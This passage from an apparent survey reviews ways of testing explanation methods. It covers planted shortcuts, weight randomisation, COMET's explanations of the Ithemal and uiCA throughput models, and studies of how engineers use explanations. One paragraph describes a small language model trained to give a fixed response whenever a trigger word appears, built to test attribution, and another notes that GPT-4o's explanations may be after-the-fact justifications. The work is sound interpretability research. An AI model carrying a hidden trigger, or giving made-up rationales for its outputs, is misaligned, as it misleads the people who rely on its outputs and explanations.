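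The plain gradient's score of 0.98 is less impressive than it looks, because the gradient measures almost the same quantity that the researchers used as the true importance. The gradient is how fast the output changes as a feature changes. For the table, the researchers defined a feature's true importance as the change in output when the feature falls by one hundredth of its range. LIME scored 0.56, but it was estimating the effect of a much larger change.

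The time-series results also show the effect of feature size. KernelSHAP treated each of up to 1,251 time steps as a separate feature and scored 0.007. A related method, T-SHAP, scored 0.42 using windows covering a tenth of the series. The two methods differ in other ways, but Miró-Nicolau and colleagues suggest that single time steps miss the strong dependence between neighbouring values.

### Planting a shortcut in the training data

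A small handwritten model may behave quite differently from a trained network. Researchers can instead give a trained network a known reason for its predictions by planting a shortcut, a simple cue that predicts the answer, in its training data.

In *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021) tested explanation methods on text classifiers trained to follow a known rule. They inserted invented tokens into copies of real examples, labelled the copies by a rule about those tokens, and added them to the training data, making it 20% larger. They then checked that the networks had learned the rule by testing them on new texts that followed it. These networks were at least 99.7% accurate, while networks trained only on the original data were 50% accurate, no better than chance.

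The table shows how well LIME found the planted tokens when explaining the predictions of BERT, a language model. The score is the share of LIME's top-ranked tokens that belonged to the shortcut, counting the top token for the first rule and the top two for the others.

| Rule that sets the label | Short film reviews | Long film reviews | Wikipedia comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
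| One token, but only if another is present | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| The order of two tokens | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.78 |

A test with only the first rule would have made LIME look almost perfect. COMET's accuracy test resembles that rule, because one listed feature is enough to determine the prediction.

Researchers must check that the model has learned the shortcut. Lee and colleagues trained a small language model to give a fixed response whenever a prompt contained a trigger word. In the version that followed the trigger more reliably, removing one word at a time put all of the attribution on the trigger, while LIME put 37% there. In the less reliable version, no method put more than 8% there. Someone who saw only the second result might blame the explanation methods, when the cause is probably the model's inconsistency. *Benchmarking Time-localized Explanations for Audio Classification Models*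 (2025) describes a simple check in which the researchers added coughs to recordings of happy speech. The model's score for recognising happiness (the area under the ROC curve) rose from 0.761 to 0.943, which is good evidence that it had learned to use coughs.

An explainer can also highlight a shortcut that the model doesn't use. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added a hospital tag to the hand X-rays of one age group. They trained one model that relied on the tag and a control that didn't, then compared each model's explanations with an ideal one that marked only the tag. With plain gradients, the similarity was 0.65 for the model that used the tag and 0.56 for the control. In a similar test on photographs of dogs, the control scored higher, 0.76 against 0.71. A highlighted tag is therefore weak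 evidence that a model relies on it. The explanation methods were also poor at revealing a shortcut based on background blur. In response, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that explanations do contain information about unknown shortcuts, even if people have trouble finding it.

*Are We Merely Justifying Results ex Post Facto?* (2025) proposes testing directly for such false alarms by adding a feature after training that correlates with the model's output but has no effect on it. A good explainer should give this feature no importance. For COMET, an engineer could add the number of different registers to the list of features. The test model C ignores this number, so any explanation that includes it is wrong.

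Researchers can also plant reasons in a language model to test its explanations of its own decisions. *Self-Interpretability* (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o to give chosen weights to the attributes of different options. The weights the model used in its decisions correlated at 0.84 with the chosen ones. The weights it reported also correlated with those it used, and more strongly after training on accurate reports. Models without the first round of fine-tuning gave reports almost unrelated to these weights, so general knowledge doesn't explain the result.

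The same approach would work for Ithemal, whose code is public. An engineer could choose a rare instruction that COMET can replace, add it to copies of some training blocks, label those copies as taking 10 cycles, and retrain. If adding the instruction to new blocks moves the retrained model's prediction to about 10, but has no such effect on an Ithemal trained without those copies, COMET should identify that instruction as the reason for the prediction. A second version could make the 10-cycle label depend on two instructions appearing together.

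### Randomising the model's weights

An explanation of what a model has learned should change if the model loses that knowledge. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the trained weights of image classifiers with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the explanations before and after. Explanations from plain gradients and GradCAM changed substantially. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, and they looked much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model. In a second test, on models trained with shuffled labels, Guided Backpropagation still highlighted parts of the image that a person might find convincing.

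Later work made this test less decisive. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the results depend on the task, and Guided Backpropagation passed a modified version of the test. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) showed that explanations made of pure noise score very well, because noise never resembles the explanation from before the randomisation. They also showed that randomising only the upper layers leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers don't respond to part of an image, that part stays irrelevant whatever the upper layers do, and a faithful explanation should keep ignoring it. When they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the prediction, Guided Backpropagation did better than plain gradients.

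*Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats passing these tests as necessary but not sufficient. Binder's results show that passing shouldn't be required when part of the network keeps its trained weights. The test can reveal a method that ignores the model, but it shouldn't be used to rank methods that respond to the model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends using networks with random weights as a control group. The title refers to a 2009 brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found apparent responses to photographs in a dead salmon. Similarly, a simple classifier could partly predict the sentiment of film reviews from the internal values of a BERT network with random weights. A finding about a trained network should therefore be clearly stronger than the same finding about random ones.

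An engineer could test COMET by using it to explain the same blocks for the trained Ithemal and for several copies with random weights. If the explanations included the number of instructions about equally often for both, they might be faithful to each network, but they would be poor evidence of what Ithemal had learned from its training data. The similarity could come from the network's design or from COMET's edits to the blocks.

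## What the features in an explanation reveal about a model's errors

One reason to explain a cost model is to find out why it makes larger errors than another. COMET's main finding is that its explanations of Ithemal, the less accurate model, more often include the number of instructions, while its explanations of uiCA more often include particular instructions and dependencies. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that more accurate cost models rely more on fine features.

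### Ithemal and uiCA

The researchers explained both models' predictions for 200 random blocks, once for Haswell chips and once for Skylake. They calculated each model's average percentage error and the share of its explanations that included each type of feature. They repeated this with 100 blocks from Clang (a compiler), 100 from OpenBLAS (a linear algebra library), and 50 from each of six categories, such as blocks that load from memory and blocks that do vector arithmetic.

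The pattern held in every category except "Store", which covers blocks that write to memory. There the two models had similar errors, and each type of feature was about equally common in their explanations. Chaudhary and colleagues count this as further support, because the difference in explanations disappeared together with the difference in error.

The Store result is the most useful of these comparisons, because the models stay the same while the gap between their errors changes. But the blocks themselves could cause both similarities. These chips can make only one memory write per cycle. If that limit sets the speed of most Store blocks, any reasonable model will predict them well and depend on the writes. With only 50 blocks, a share near 50% has a standard error of 7 percentage points, so the comparison could also miss a sizeable difference.

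### Whether finer features mean a better model

There is good reason to expect some link between the features a model uses and its errors. Suppose half of all eight-instruction blocks take 2 cycles and the other half take 4. A model that uses only the number of instructions must give them all the same prediction. Its lowest possible average error is 25%, which it gets by predicting 2 every time. A model needs finer features to do better, but having them doesn't guarantee a lower error. A model that tells the two groups apart but swaps their predictions has an average error of 75%.

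The comparison of Ithemal and uiCA can't show much more than this, because it covers only two models, however many blocks the researchers explain. The two also differ in kind, since Ithemal is a neural network and uiCA is a hand-written simulator designed to track individual instructions and dependencies. uiCA's explanations might therefore be finer even if its predictions were poor. COMET's edits favour some types of feature over others, but the researchers explained both models with the same settings, so this bias probably affects the shares more than the gap between the models.

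Other comparisons go against the pattern. Abel and Reineke's baseline formula counts only instructions and memory accesses, yet it is more accurate than llvm-mca, which uses finer features. Chaudhary and colleagues give this as a reason their result was not obvious in advance.

Another example comes from Heinrich and colleagues' comparison of seven learned database cost models, which included an old, simple design called Flat Vector. For each type of operator in a query plan, Flat Vector adds up the number of rows those operators are expected to process. It ignores how the operators connect. In one test, the models had to choose between reading a whole table and using an index, and guessing would score 0.5. Flat Vector scored 0.57. Four of the five models that use the structure of the plan scored between 0.46 and 0.54. The fifth, DACE, which takes PostgreSQL's cost estimates as an input,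 scored 0.64, the same as PostgreSQL.

Concorde, which predicts the speed of whole programs, also predicts well from summaries. Its network receives statistics about how much each processor component limits the program, while a rival called TAO takes individual instructions as input. For a processor based on Arm's N1 design, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues report an average error of 3.5% for Concorde and 7.8% for TAO. But the formulas behind Concorde's statistics use fine details, including which instructions depend on which, so a coarse input can still contain fine information.

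These examples are about the inputs that models receive, not the ones they rely on, which are the subject of COMET's finding. A model can receive a fine-grained feature and make little use of it, as Ithemal may do with division.

### The division block

The six-instruction block with a slow division on line 4, described earlier, takes 39 cycles on a Haswell chip.

| Model | Prediction | Error | COMET's explanation |
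|---|---|---|---|
| Ithemal | 23 cycles | 41% too low | Number of instructions |
| uiCA | 36 cycles | 8% too low | The division, and a dependency from line 3 to line 6 |

Chaudhary and colleagues suggest that Ithemal gives too little weight to slow instructions and dependencies. That may be right, but the number of instructions alone can't explain why Ithemal predicts 23 cycles for this block. In the paper's other case study, Ithemal predicts 2 cycles for a block of five instructions, and a sixth instruction would not normally add 21 cycles. The explanation means only that the prediction usually stays between 22.5 and 23.5 cycles when COMET alters this block but keeps six instructions.

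COMET's threshold requires Ithemal's prediction to stay in that range for at least 70% of those altered copies, but COMET leaves the division in place in only about half of them. So even if the prediction stays in range for every copy with the division, it must also stay in range for at least 40% of the copies without it. Some of these will contain another slow operation, such as signed division. If most of them don't, Ithemal's prediction depends on something else that the copies share, such as the `lea` on line 3, which COMET can't replace, or the size of the registers.

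An engineer can check this by replacing the division with a multiplication, then running Ithemal and timing the chip on both versions. If the measured time falls by far more than Ithemal's prediction, Ithemal gives the division too little weight. If Ithemal's prediction also falls steeply, the prediction did depend on the division, and the explanation was misleading.

The explanation of uiCA has a different limitation. It identifies features behind the 36 cycles but doesn't help explain the 3 missing cycles. Since uiCA is a simulator, an engineer can instead check its detailed output to see where in the processor it found the bottleneck.

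For the five-instruction block, COMET explained both models' correct predictions by the two memory writes, so Ithemal's explanations are not always coarse. This suggests that comparing blocks Ithemal predicts well with blocks it predicts badly would be a better test of the link between feature size and error, because the model would stay the same. The blocks should also have the same length, because length affects how easily the number of instructions passes COMET's test.

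### Retraining with finer inputs

Chaudhary and colleagues expect neural networks that explicitly use fine features to predict better, and they propose using COMET's explanations during training to encourage this. An experiment could test the idea by training three versions of Ithemal on the same blocks:

1. the original version;
2. a version whose input marks which instructions depend on which;
3. a version with the same number of marks in random places.

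The third version shows whether extra inputs help by themselves. The engineer would train each version several times, then measure its error on new blocks and explain its predictions with the same COMET settings. The results for the second version, compared with the other two, would have these meanings:

| Explanations | Error | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Finer | Lower | Supports the link between fine features and accuracy |
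| Finer | Unchanged | Relying on finer features isn't enough |
| Unchanged | Lower | The marks help in a way that COMET's explanations miss |

GRANITE, the later throughput predictor, already marks dependencies in its input, but its network design also differs from Ithemal's, so comparing the two would not isolate the effect of marking dependencies.

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues ran the part of such an experiment that measures error. Concorde's basic version had an average error of 3.32%. Adding information about pipeline stalls reduced this to 2.4%, and adding the time that instructions spend waiting and executing reduced it to 2.03%. Concorde has no formula for wrongly guessed branches, so the researchers also checked whether these caused the largest remaining errors. They did not, since the average error was 1.82% in the stretches of code with the most wrong guesses and 2.16% in those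 with the fewest.

Errors can come from gaps in the training data as well as from missing inputs. Ithemal already receives `div` as a token, so it may have seen too few divisions in training. Heinrich and colleagues found a similar problem in database models. Only about 10% of the table scans in their training data used an index, and the index helped in all of them. Many models then chose an index even for queries that returned most of a table, where an index is slower. Without adding any features, the researchers trained the models further on 500 random queries, each run both with and without an index. The total running time of the chosen plans fell by up to 45%, and the plans chosen by one model, Zero-Shot, took 95 seconds, compared with 116 for PostgreSQL's. For Ithemal, adding blocks with divisions to the training data would be a simpler first step than redesigning the input.

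### Comparing importance with running time

Explanations are easier to check for database queries than for basic blocks, because the database system can time each operator in a query plan separately. The explanation tool from Heinrich and colleagues checks each operator's importance score against these times. One of the tool's four methods blanks out the network's internal values for an operator and measures how much the predicted time changes.

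In Heinrich and colleagues' opening example, Zero-Shot predicted 240 milliseconds for a query that took 760. The join, which matches rows from two tables, was the slowest operator and had the highest importance, 0.82. The aggregate, which condenses many rows into a result such as a count, scored 0.19, and one of the table scans scored 0.11. The running times didn't support ranking the aggregate above the scan, so Heinrich and colleagues infer that the model can't yet rank these two operators correctly by running time.

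But a wrong order for two minor operators is unlikely to account for 520 missing milliseconds. Most of the error probably comes from the join, where importance and running time agree. A high score for the join means that the prediction depends heavily on it, but the model can still misestimate the join's running time.

Across many queries, operators that ran longer often had higher importance scores. But aggregates often scored high despite being fast, and Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the model overweights them. Their position in the plan could also explain the scores. An aggregate is usually one of the last steps, and networks of this kind pass information up the plan from operator to operator, so blanking out a late step may also remove information about everything before it. Testing plans that end with a different operator would show whether position matters.

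A mismatch can also be harmless. A filter that discards 99% of a table's rows takes little time to run, but a good model should depend on it heavily because the filter determines how many rows the join has to process.

The tool also revealed accurate predictions whose importance scores didn't match the running times. Heinrich and colleagues take these as a sign that a model can be accurate without having learned what it should. A feature that merely correlates with the real cause may be enough to make predictions accurate on familiar queries. An engineer who sees this mismatch should test the model on queries where the correlation doesn't hold, such as a fast query with an unusually large aggregate.

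### Reqo's explanations by subtree

*Reqo* (Chang, Kamali and Kantere, 2025) builds the explanation into the cost model. Its unit of explanation is the subtree, which is an operator and everything beneath it in the plan. A complete subtree can run on its own, unlike a single join, which needs scans to supply its rows. PostgreSQL records how long each subtree takes.

Reqo turns the subtree and the whole plan into lists of numbers, and a small network uses both lists to estimate the subtree's share of the total running time. To get an operator's own share, Reqo takes the share of the operator's subtree and subtracts the shares of the subtrees directly beneath the operator. If a join's subtree has a share of 0.9 and the two scans beneath it have shares of 0.6 and 0.1, the join's own share is 0.2.

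Chang and colleagues tested how often each model picked out the parts of a plan that took the most time. Reqo with its explanation network beat PostgreSQL on every measure, and by nearly 20% in accuracy on TPC-DS, the benchmark with the most complex queries. The learned models without the network did worse than PostgreSQL on almost every measure. With Reqo, an engineer can see which part of a query will probably be slow before running it, and start tuning there.

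Chang and colleagues train Reqo's explanation network to match measured running times, not what the cost prediction depends on. This makes Reqo useful for improving queries but much less useful for finding the model's errors. Suppose the predicted cost is far too low because the model underestimates a join. The explanation network could still correctly attribute 80% of the running time to that join, and the engineer would see a sensible explanation beside a bad prediction. In the tool by Heinrich and colleagues, a mismatch between importance and running time is a possible clue about the model, but Reqo's training removes that mismatch.

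The two parts of Reqo use the same lists of numbers, so they are not completely independent. An engineer can test the connection by replacing a subtree with a lower-cost one and checking whether the predicted cost falls by about as much as the explanation implies.

### Concorde's attribution to processor components

Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues use explanations to study the processor instead of the model. They start from a design with every component at its largest setting, change the settings to those of the N1-based design, and use Shapley values to divide the resulting slowdown among the components.

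One of their examples shows why the order of changes matters. They shrank the caches and the load queue, which holds memory reads in progress, for part of a search program. The program slows down badly only when both are small, so whichever they shrank second seemed to cause most of the slowdown. The load queue seemed to cause about nine times as much slowdown as the caches when they shrank the caches first, but almost none when they shrank the load queue first. The Shapley values, which average over both orders, attribute slightly more of the slowdown to the caches.

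Enlarging only the caches would recover nearly all of the loss, because a small load queue does almost no harm when the caches are large. Enlarging only the load queue would recover about 90%. An engineer choosing which component to enlarge needs these separate effects as well as the Shapley values, which could easily be misread as meaning that larger caches would recover only about half of the loss.

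The full study covered 29 programs and took about 143 million predictions. Concorde made them in about an hour, while the researchers estimate that a conventional simulator would need about a month on a server with 1,024 cores. From the results, engineers can see which components slow each program. The load queue and the reorder buffer, which tracks instructions until they finish, were prominent bottlenecks for Google's programs, while a program that plays the board game Go was slowed most by wrongly predicted branches. On average, the search program seemed to depend little on cache size, but about 10% of the sampled stretches depended on it heavily.

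These conclusions apply to the processor only if Concorde is accurate enough. Its average error for this design is about 3%, so if a component changes a program's speed by 2%, Concorde could miss the effect or predict it in the wrong direction. The errors may partly cancel when Concorde is used to compare two versions of the same code, but an engineer should confirm small effects with the slower simulator.

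### Explaining the error itself

Engineers can also explain a model's error directly. Gouveia and Gouveia (2026), in *Machine-Learning-Based Correction of Analytical NPU Performance Models*, did this at Arm for a chip that runs neural networks. Arm has a fast hand-built model of the chip and a slow, detailed simulation. Gouveia and Gouveia trained decision trees to predict the ratio between the two results, then used SHAP to find which features the predicted ratio depended on.

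For one operation, only 44.3% of the hand-built model's estimates were within 5% of the simulation. The correction depended most on the estimate itself over all samples, but most on the size and layout of the data for the 20 worst estimates. Gouveia and Gouveia then grouped the samples by two of the size features and measured the hand-built model's error in each group. The large errors were concentrated in a few groups, where the data didn't fit the regular pattern the model assumes.

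They warn that SHAP scores don't prove causation. But the comparison of groups doesn't depend on SHAP being right, because anyone can calculate the errors directly after choosing the features to group by. An engineer could do the same for Ithemal by training a small model to predict Ithemal's error from the features in COMET's list.

### Conclusions from one explanation and from many

An engineer can use one explanation, one prediction and one measured time to choose which edit to try next. For the division block, the next edit is to replace the division. If Ithemal's prediction and the chip's measured time respond very differently to the edit, the engineer has found a specific fault in how Ithemal handles this block. This test doesn't show whether other blocks have the same fault, or whether the input, the network or the training data causes it.

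Explaining many predictions can show whether a fault is common, provided that the sample includes accurate predictions as well as bad ones. Suppose an engineer explains 100 blocks that Ithemal predicts well and 100 of similar length that it predicts badly. If the number of instructions is the whole explanation for 20 of the accurate predictions and 60 of the bad ones, the difference is 40 percentage points, with a standard error of about 6 points. After checking that the pattern holds on new blocks, the engineer could treat such an explanation as a warning that Ithemal's prediction for similar code may be wrong.

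That result would still apply only to Ithemal. A general claim about cost models needs evidence from many models, preferably of the same kind and with a range of errors. Versions of Ithemal saved at different points in training would be an easy place to start. To show that reliance on coarse features causes the errors, an engineer would have to change what the model relies on and see whether the errors shrink.

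## Testing explanations with engineers

A faithful explanation can still be no help to the engineer who reads it. To find out whether it helps, researchers have to give people a task and compare those who got the explanation with those who didn't.

Chaudhary and colleagues report no such study for COMET. Patel and colleagues support Agua with problems they solved themselves, such as Aurora's unsteady sending rate, and Heinrich and colleagues support their database tool with example queries of their own. These cases show that a method's inventors can use it, but other engineers may get less from it, because the inventors chose the examples and already knew how to read the output.

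### Four things to measure

"Helps" can mean at least four things, and each needs its own measurement.

| Measure | What researchers record | Example with Ithemal |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | How clear, useful or trustworthy people say the explanation is | An engineer rates the explanation from 1 to 5 |
| Understanding | How closely people can predict the model's output | An engineer guesses Ithemal's new prediction after a multiplication replaces the division |
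| Error detection | How often people reject wrong predictions and accept right ones | An engineer sees a prediction of 23 cycles and decides whether to believe it |
| Success at the job | The quality of the finished work and the time it took | An engineer reduces Ithemal's error on new blocks |

Measuring error detection requires two figures, the share of wrong predictions that engineers reject and the share of correct predictions that they accept, because an engineer who rejects every prediction catches all the errors but also discards all the correct predictions. The opposite fault is over-trust, which means accepting predictions that the engineer had good reason to reject.

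### What people say they want

Fault localization tools rank the parts of a program by how likely they are to contain a bug. Kochhar, Xia and colleagues (2016), in *Practitioners' Expectations on Automated Fault Localization*, asked 386 practitioners how large these parts should be. The most popular answer was the method (a named function, often dozens of lines long), followed closely by the single statement.

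*Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?* (Parnin and Orso, 2011) had already tested whether a ranked list of statements helps programmers debug. Participants debugged two programs with or without the list. It made the more experienced participants faster on the easier program but did not clearly help on the harder one. Moving the faulty statement up or down the list made little difference, partly because participants jumped around the list instead of working through it in order. They often could not recognise the fault when they saw the faulty statement out of context. Developers may therefore ask for a fine-grained location but still need the surrounding code to use it.

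Researchers have also asked people to rate explanations of language models that write code. *Enabling Global, Human-Centered Explanations for LLMs* (2025) presents CodeQ, which finds the earlier tokens that each new token depends on and groups them into categories such as loops, conditionals and punctuation. In a survey of 37 researchers and students, 89% agreed that CodeQ would be useful for fine-tuning a model, and 78% found its syntax-based explanations of code completion informative. Only 52% found the charts for those explanations easy to read. Some participants said that token-level explanations are too fine-grained, but the study didn't include any token-level explanations for comparison.

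Before showing CodeQ's explanations, the researchers asked participants to mark the tokens that they thought were responsible for an output. They then compared the participants' tokens with CodeQ's by dividing the number of tokens in both sets by the number in either. The average was 0.074 for code completion and 0.306 for writing tests. For scale, two sets of five tokens with one in common would score 1/9, or 0.11. Like agreement with expert-defined features, this overlap measures whether an explanation is intuitive. A faithful method should score low if the model relies on different tokens than people expect.

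Before they saw the explanations, the participants also judged whether each of the ten outputs was correct. Eight of the outputs were wrong. Asking them again afterwards would have measured whether CodeQ helps people catch errors. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test CodeQ in real work.

A low rating for an explanation can also reflect a problem with the model. *WheaCha* (2021) explains a model's choice of name for a piece of code by finding the training programs the model learned that name from. The researchers showed the results to people with at least two years' experience of developing machine learning models. Some considered the explanations accurate but not very helpful, because the model seemed to use almost random details of the text. Someone deciding whether to deploy that model would find this very useful to know.

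*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (2025) combines a survey with a test of faithfulness. Its method, FeatureSHAP, calculates Shapley values for meaningful pieces of a prompt, such as a clause of the instructions or a statement of code, so a prompt of 200 tokens might have only eight features. The researchers inserted nonsense sentences, including one about zebras navigating caves, and kept only the cases where the model's output stayed exactly the same. They expected the inserted sentence to score close to zero. This check is sensible but imperfect, because Shapley values also count cases where other parts of the prompt are missing, and the inserted sentence might affect the output in those cases.

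The researchers then surveyed 37 people and report that respondents found the explanations helped them interpret outputs and make better-informed decisions. They recruited the respondents through their own academic network, and acquaintances may rate the explanations more generously than strangers would.

### Do readers understand the features?

The Feature Understandability Scale measures how well people understand the features themselves. For each feature, people rate eight or nine statements from 1 to 5, covering what the feature means, how it is measured and how it relates to the outcome. *Improving Explanations* used the scale on a dataset about telephone customers and another about smokers. It collected 163 responses and kept 54 after removing incomplete and very fast ones, which left about 13.5 ratings per feature.

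People found "partner" the hardest feature in the first dataset and "hearing (left)" the hardest in the second. Both are ordinary words, but the researchers suspect that people didn't know how the values were recorded. COMET could have the same problem. Engineers know the word "dependency", but some may take it to mean only read-after-write dependencies, while COMET also lists two other types. A short pilot with the scale would show which features need a definition next to them.

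The scale records how well people think they understand a feature, which may differ from how well they do. It also doesn't show whether a statement about a familiar feature is true. For example, one of the paper's sample explanations gives a customer's tenure as 6487.79. Tenure is easy to understand, but this value is plainly wrong, because the public dataset records tenure in months and the customer would have stayed for more than 540 years.

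### Trust and agreement in code review

Gao, Muñoz Barón and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review*, compared what participants said with what they did. All 34 had programming experience, and about half worked as developers. Each decided whether to accept nine real changes to a public Python repository. Three changes came with only a recommendation from GPT-4o, three also had a list of review comments, and three had the recommendation, the comments and explanations attached to highlighted lines of code.

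| What participants saw | Trust (1 to 5) | Agreement with the AI | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | 3.41 | 67% | 164 s |
| Recommendation and comments | 3.77 | 89% | 148 s |
| Recommendation, comments and line-by-line explanations | 3.99 | 77% | 166 s |

Participants trusted the most detailed version most but agreed most often with the middle one. Gao and colleagues suggest that detail makes an AI seem credible but also gives people more to object to. That is plausible, but the fall in agreement from 89% to 77% could be due to chance. After correction for multiple comparisons, the only reliable differences were in trust between the first and third rows and in agreement between the first and second. A faulty shuffling routine also paired some code changes with some versions more often than others, so the code may account for part of the differences.

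The study can't show whether more agreement with the AI is better, because every recommendation matched the project's real decision. Someone who followed the AI without reading anything would have scored 100%. One participant found the AI's argument plausible but thought the recommendation contradicted it, and so overruled the recommendation. The study counts this as a mistake, although a reviewer who checks whether the reasons support the conclusion is doing the job well. Gao and colleagues propose a follow-up that includes flawed recommendations.

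They also don't claim that the explanations are faithful. GPT-4o wrote them itself, and they may be justifications made up after the fact.

### Predicting a model without catching its mistakes

A series of experiments on apartment prices provides the clearest evidence that people can understand a model better without getting better at detecting its errors. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) recruited 3,800 members of the public to estimate prices in New York with help from a linear model. Some people saw a model with two features, and others saw one with eight. Half of each group also saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 for each bathroom. Everyone saw the same predictions for nearly all the apartments, so differences in people's behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

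In the first experiment, 1,250 people saw 12 apartments. For each one, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. A comparison group had no model. People who saw the coefficients of the two-feature model were the best at guessing its predictions, but they didn't follow those predictions more closely than people who saw the eight-feature model as a black box. Following them more closely would have improved their estimates on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate than its users.

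The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model counted every bathroom at full value and predicted far too high a price. People who could see the coefficients corrected this error less than people who couldn't. The second experiment repeated the first with prices closer to the national average, and the results were the same.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues conclude from two further experiments that the coefficients had distracted people from the odd combination of rooms. In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who saw the coefficients then corrected its mistakes better than in the first two experiments. In the fourth, when people read a note that an apartment was unusual, the difference between the clear model and the black box essentially disappeared.

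The participants were members of the public looking at a whole linear model, so the size of the effect may not carry over to engineers who read a two-feature explanation from COMET. The remedy would still take little effort to try in a throughput tool, which could warn engineers that a block is unlike the training data before showing them an explanation.

The number of features also mattered, and a complete explanation of a model can be harder to use than none. People who saw all eight coefficients were worse than the other groups at guessing the model's predictions, and their own price estimates were less accurate.

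### Data scientists and planted faults

Experts can also accept an explanation without examining it. Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company work with a model that predicts whether someone earns more than $50,000. Each had charts either from SHAP or from a tool that displayed a generalized additive model, which can be read directly because it adds up a separate curve for each feature.

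The researchers had planted faults in the data. For example, they set the age of 10% of the high earners to 38, as if someone had filled in missing ages with the average. The predictions then rose sharply at that age. Participants got credit for any sign of confusion or suspicion in their answers.

| Problem | Participants who noticed |
|---|---|
| The data are from 1994 and may not suit the present | 10 of 11 |
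| Twenty misclassified people are too few to show how to improve the model | 8 of 11 |
| Many high earners have the same filled-in age | 4 of 11 |
| Two columns contain the same information | 3 of 11 |
| Someone divided working hours into arbitrary ranges | 3 of 11 |
| One type of employer appears under three names | 1 of 11 |

Participants could spot the first two problems from general experience. The other four show up in the charts, and no more than four people noticed any of them. Yet participants rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. One participant couldn't think of a reason for the peak at age 38 but decided that it made sense because the explanation showed it so clearly.

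In a follow-up survey of 197 data scientists, about half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared to be the most important. Anyone who believed these charts should have hesitated to deploy the model, because the charts showed it relying on the wrong features. Participants who saw the rearranged charts had less confidence in the model, but they were no less confident that the explanations were reasonable, no more likely to voice suspicion, and about as willing to deploy the model. Across all groups, about two thirds of participants rated the model highly for deployment.

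Only 5.6% of participants could accurately say what the scores in an explanation of a single prediction stood for, and 54.6% didn't understand them at all. People who used the additive model read the charts more accurately than those who used SHAP. More experienced participants also read the charts better and were more reluctant to deploy the model.

The survey had no group without charts, so it can't show whether the charts made people more eager to deploy. A later paper, Kaur et al. (2024), cites several other studies in which practitioners and lay users misused or over-trusted such tools.

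### Deciding which question to answer

A test can also fail because the explanation answers a different question from the one in the task. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) sorts people's questions about image classifiers in two ways. The first is whether a question is about one answer ("why husky?") or compares two ("why husky and not shih-tzu?"). The second is whether it concerns a narrow class, such as huskies, or a broad one, such as dogs. The paper calls this second distinction granularity, but it refers to the class in the question, not the size of the features in the explanation.

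The same distinctions apply to throughput. COMET explains why the model predicts about 23 cycles for the division block. An engineer who has measured 39 cycles wants to know why the prediction is 23 and not 39, and the useful answer is whatever change would raise it to 39. If the engineer can't repair the model using COMET's explanation, the problem may be that it answers a different question, rather than the size of its features. Researchers should therefore write the task first and then choose an explanation that addresses it.

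### A test for a throughput predictor

No study described here compares coarse and fine explanations that are equally faithful, so none can show which size helps more. A company whose compiler engineers already use a learned predictor such as Ithemal could run the comparison in five steps:

1. **Plant the errors.** Retrain a copy of the engineers' own model on data with several known faults. One fault could be to record blocks with two memory writes as taking 1 cycle, although the chip needs 2. Check on new blocks that the copy has learned each fault and that the original model doesn't share it.
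2. **Write two true explanations for each block.** For this fault, the coarse one is "the block writes to memory twice", and the fine one is "lines 2 and 5 write to memory".
3. **Match their faithfulness.** Measure the precision of each on 5,000 fresh perturbations. These blocks are fast, so count a prediction as unchanged only if it stays within a quarter of a cycle. Keep only blocks where both explanations reach 0.8 and differ by no more than 0.03, and where precision is much lower with no features kept.
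4. **Write a false explanation.** Give it the same form and length as the fine one, but name instructions that don't influence the prediction. Its precision should be no higher than that of randomly chosen instructions.
5. **Assign the engineers at random** to four groups: no explanation, coarse, fine and false. All the groups see the same blocks and predictions. Afterwards, tell the engineers about the planted faults and the false explanations.

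Each engineer gets 24 blocks, and the model's predictions are wrong for 12 of them. Some of the correct predictions should also have explanations that mention memory writes, or engineers will learn to reject a prediction whenever they see those words. For each block, the engineer first decides whether the prediction is within 20% of the true time, which measures error detection, and then guesses what the model would predict after a specified edit, which measures understanding.

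The engineers' task is to repair the model. Each one has an hour to choose 200 blocks from a large pool. The researchers add those blocks to the training data with their correct times, retrain the model, and measure its error on blocks that nobody has seen. The engineers rate the explanations only at the end, so that the rating can't influence their work.

The researchers should choose one main measure in advance, such as the share of the 24 predictions that an engineer judges correctly. If the difference between two groups is as large as the standard deviation of the engineers' scores, 17 people per group give an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a difference half that size with the same probability takes about 64 people per group, or 256 engineers across four groups, which few companies could spare.

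In a smaller team, each engineer can work without explanations, with coarse ones and with fine ones, on different blocks and in a random order. Gao and colleagues calculated that 34 participants were enough to detect a medium-sized effect with this kind of design. The false explanations should come last, because an engineer who notices one may distrust any that follow. In that final round, half the team should get true explanations instead, so that practice and tiredness affect both halves equally.

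The comparisons between groups would then have these meanings:

| Result | Meaning |
|---|---|
| True explanations improve error detection and false ones don't | The content of the explanations helps |
| True and false explanations improve it equally | Any explanation makes engineers look harder, whatever it says |
| Engineers with false explanations miss more errors than those with none | The engineers over-trust explanations |
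| Engineers rate true explanations highly but work no better with them | The explanations are popular but not useful for this job |
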